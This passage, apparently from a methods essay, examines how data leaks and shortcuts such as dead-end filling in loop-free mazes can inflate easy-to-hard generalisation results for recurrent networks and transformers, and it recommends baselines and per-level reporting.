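| D | 80% → 20% | 50% → 90% | 90% → 92% |

Model B can't solve anything, but it seems to generalise as well as model A. Model C seems to have learned a skill on easy problems and failed to extend it, but it never had the skill. A researcher might therefore give it more computation on the hard problems, which wouldn't help. Model D loses most of its skill, but a growing leak hides the loss.

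Accuracy alone can't separate these cases. If the researcher also knows c, the skill follows from

s = (a − c) / (1 − c).

Running the shortcut by itself gives an estimate of c, provided the shortcut works about as well on problems the model can't solve as on those it can.

Prefix sums avoid the problem of leakage. If the input bits are fair coin tosses, a solver that ignores even one of the first n bits can do no better than chance on the nth answer. In *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022) trained networks on 32-bit strings, and the networks then got every bit of the answer right on over 97% of 512-bit strings, which leakage cannot explain.

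### Maze solvers that generalised to larger mazes

Results on mazes are more open to doubt. In *Can You Learn an Algorithm?* (2021), Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues trained recurrent networks on 50,000 mazes of 9×9 pixels and tested them on mazes of 13×13. A recurrent network applies the same block of layers repeatedly, so it can use more computation on a harder problem by repeating the block more times. Networks trained with 20 repetitions solved about half of the larger mazes, and more than 70% when given five extra repetitions at test time.

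Bansal and colleagues did much better by feeding the maze back into the network at every repetition and training it to improve partly finished solutions. After training on 9×9 mazes, their networks solved 97% of 59×59 mazes and 74% of 201×201 mazes. The failed solutions each had at most seven wrong pixels. They concluded that the network "autonomously synthesizes a scalable algorithm".

All these mazes came from the same kind of generator, a randomized depth-first search. It starts in one room and repeatedly opens a wall into a neighbouring room it hasn't visited, backtracking when there is none. Because it never opens a wall into a visited room, the maze has no loops and only one path from start to goal. The start was also always a dead end. Both properties hold at every size, so testing on larger mazes can't reveal whether a network depends on them.

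Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024), in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, changed each property separately. They tested DT-Net, the best maze network from Bansal and colleagues, and PI-Net, a similar network by another group. Given enough repetitions, DT-Net solved all 100 test mazes of the original kind at every size up to 99×99.

When the start could be any room, accuracy on 9×9 mazes fell from 100% to 72% for DT-Net and to 94% for PI-Net. Accuracy fell further when the start had more neighbours. The failure rate stayed about the same in larger mazes, which makes sense if the start's immediate surroundings cause the failures, since these surroundings hardly depend on maze size.

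Loops reduced accuracy far more. Knutson and colleagues added them by opening each remaining wall with a fixed probability, and the accuracy of both networks dropped rapidly as this probability rose. Repeating the block more than 30 times did not improve DT-Net's accuracy.

### Why loops defeat a method that works at any size

DT-Net's errors resemble those of *dead-end filling*, a simple method that repeatedly fills in any room, other than the start or goal, that has only one way out. In a maze without loops, this removes every side branch and leaves only the path from start to goal. If the maze has a loop, each room on the loop has at least two ways out, so the loop stays in the answer. Knutson and colleagues compared DT-Net with this method on 143,000 mazes of various sizes, with and without loops. The two produced identical outputs, including the mistakes, on 98.8% of the mazes.

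Dead-end filling is a correct algorithm for loop-free mazes, and a network that has learned it generalises to larger loop-free mazes. But if the claim is that the network can find shortest paths in mazes in general, dead-end filling is a shortcut that works only because the generator never makes loops.

It is easy to calculate how the method would score at each size. A maze of m × m rooms has 2m(m − 1) pairs of neighbouring rooms, and the generator opens m² − 1 passages between them. This leaves (m − 1)² walls. Opening any of them creates a loop, so if each opens with probability p, dead-end filling is right with probability

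(1 − p)^((m − 1)²).

| Maze | Remaining walls | No walls opened | p = 0.1% | p = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9×9 | 16 | 100% | 98% | 85% |
| 19×19 | 81 | 100% | 92% | 44% |
| 29×29 | 196 | 100% | 82% | 14% |
| 59×59 | 841 | 100% | 43% | 0.02% |

Researchers can therefore misjudge the same method in two ways. When the mazes have no loops, it seems to solve mazes of any size. When p is 1%, it seems to learn small mazes and fail on large ones, but it fails on large mazes because they contain more loops, which it could never handle.

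DT-Net failed on more than a quarter of the 9×9 mazes with an unrestricted start position. Dead-end filling works from any start position, so DT-Net has not learned that method exactly.

Knutson and colleagues also trained new networks on 9×9 mazes with some loops. Opening 1% of the remaining walls, which by the formula puts a loop in about 15% of the training mazes, raised overall accuracy sharply. But the new networks generalised less well to larger mazes, perhaps partly because larger test mazes at the same p also have more loops. Knutson and colleagues could not match the new networks' behaviour to any known algorithm.

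### A baseline with 18 parameters

A baseline that takes little compute would have raised these questions earlier. *Classical Energies Learn to Reason 1,000x Faster than Looped Models* (Hoover, Blayney and Whittington, 2026) provides one for Maze-Unique, a set of 30×30 mazes with a single path from start to goal. The baseline has 18 parameters, which describe how each cell affects its immediate neighbours. After 0.13 seconds of training on 1,000 solved mazes, it solved all 1,000 test mazes. Seven recurrent networks with between about 60,000 and 27 million parameters averaged between 40% and 99%.

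The small model had learned dead-end filling. Its designers helped by starting it with every open cell marked as part of the path, so it only had to remove cells. Its training and test mazes were the same size, so this was not an easy-to-hard study, but the result shows how little a high score on such mazes requires. Hoover and colleagues caution against judging larger models by puzzles this simple. Another set, Maze-Hard, requires information such as each cell's distance from the goal, and the 18-parameter model isn't enough to solve it.

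### Whether recent studies check for leakage

Tran and colleagues again trained on loop-free 9×9 mazes. With ordinary training, accuracy was 99.9% on 13×13 mazes but averaged 73.9% on 31×31, where one run solved nearly all of them and another about 48%. Their training method, which adds a second network to judge the answers, reached 99.9%. They attribute the failures to the rapid growth in the number of plausible but wrong paths. However, dead-end filling would score 100% at every size without comparing any paths, so the weaker networks may just have failed to carry out a simple local rule reliably. The comparison of training methods is informative, but without loops, other starting points or a simple baseline, we can learn little from it about finding paths in general.

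Their Sudoku test has a different problem. They trained the network on grids with 20% of the cells hidden and tested it on grids with up to 50% hidden, but they used accuracy on validation grids as hard as the test grids to choose which saved version to test. Answers to hard grids therefore influenced a result that was supposed to come from training on easy grids alone.

*The Confidence Shortcut* (2026) keeps all its mazes the same size and grades their difficulty by the length of their longest corridor. The hardest mazes are rare extremes from the same generator. The paper uses dead-end filling as a reference, which is a useful comparison, but the method solves every level because none of the mazes have loops.

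*Performative Thinking?* (2025) trains on mazes from Wilson's algorithm, which makes every loop-free maze equally likely, and tests on mazes from other generators, including Kruskal's algorithm, which tends to produce short dead ends, and depth-first search, which tends to produce long corridors. A model that relied on corridor length should do worse on some of these. But these three algorithms all produce mazes without loops, so switching between them can't show whether a model relies on the absence of loops.

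The strongest precautions are in work on graphs. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) compares simple random graphs with a "balanced" set, built so that rules of thumb don't help to find a path. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) study when a network learns such a rule. They prove that a simplified transformer with L layers can decide whether vertices are connected in graphs of diameter up to 3^L (27 for three layers), where the diameter is the longest of the shortest paths between any two vertices. Training graphs within this limit push the network towards a correct algorithm, and those beyond it push it towards a rule based on degrees. Keeping the training problems easy enough can therefore prevent a shortcut, and in their experiments this also worked for standard transformers.

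Researchers often use language models' own answers to estimate how difficult a problem is. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) does this for six benchmarks and finds that training on easy problems helps less the harder the test problems are. But this method will rate a problem as easy if models can answer it by a shortcut. Shortcuts would then be concentrated among the easy problems, and their absence from the hard ones could explain some of the drop in benefit.

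*Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) varies the representation of a task as well as its difficulty. Most of its training methods, applied only to easier tasks, improved results on harder tasks of the same form. The benefit was close to zero or negative when the same procedure appeared in another representation. Success on larger mazes likewise didn't carry over to a different kind of change.

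### What such a study should report

An easy-to-hard study should give three results for every level of difficulty, not only for the two ends:

- the model's accuracy, with each training run listed separately, because an average of 74% can hide one run near 100% and another near 48%
- the strength of each known leak, such as the number of standard deviations by which clique members stand out
- the accuracy of at least one cheap baseline, such as sorting by degree or dead-end filling

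As with a second generator, training a copy of the model on the hard problems helps check whether they are too difficult for it.

Keeping one leak constant across problem sizes can still let another grow. When cliques of 10, 43 and 173 vertices are hidden in graphs of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 vertices, sorting by degree finds about 30% of the members at each size. But the clique's eigenvalue rises from about half the upper limit of the noise eigenvalues to almost nine tenths of it, so a spectral method works better on the larger graphs. A study therefore needs to report each baseline's result at every size.
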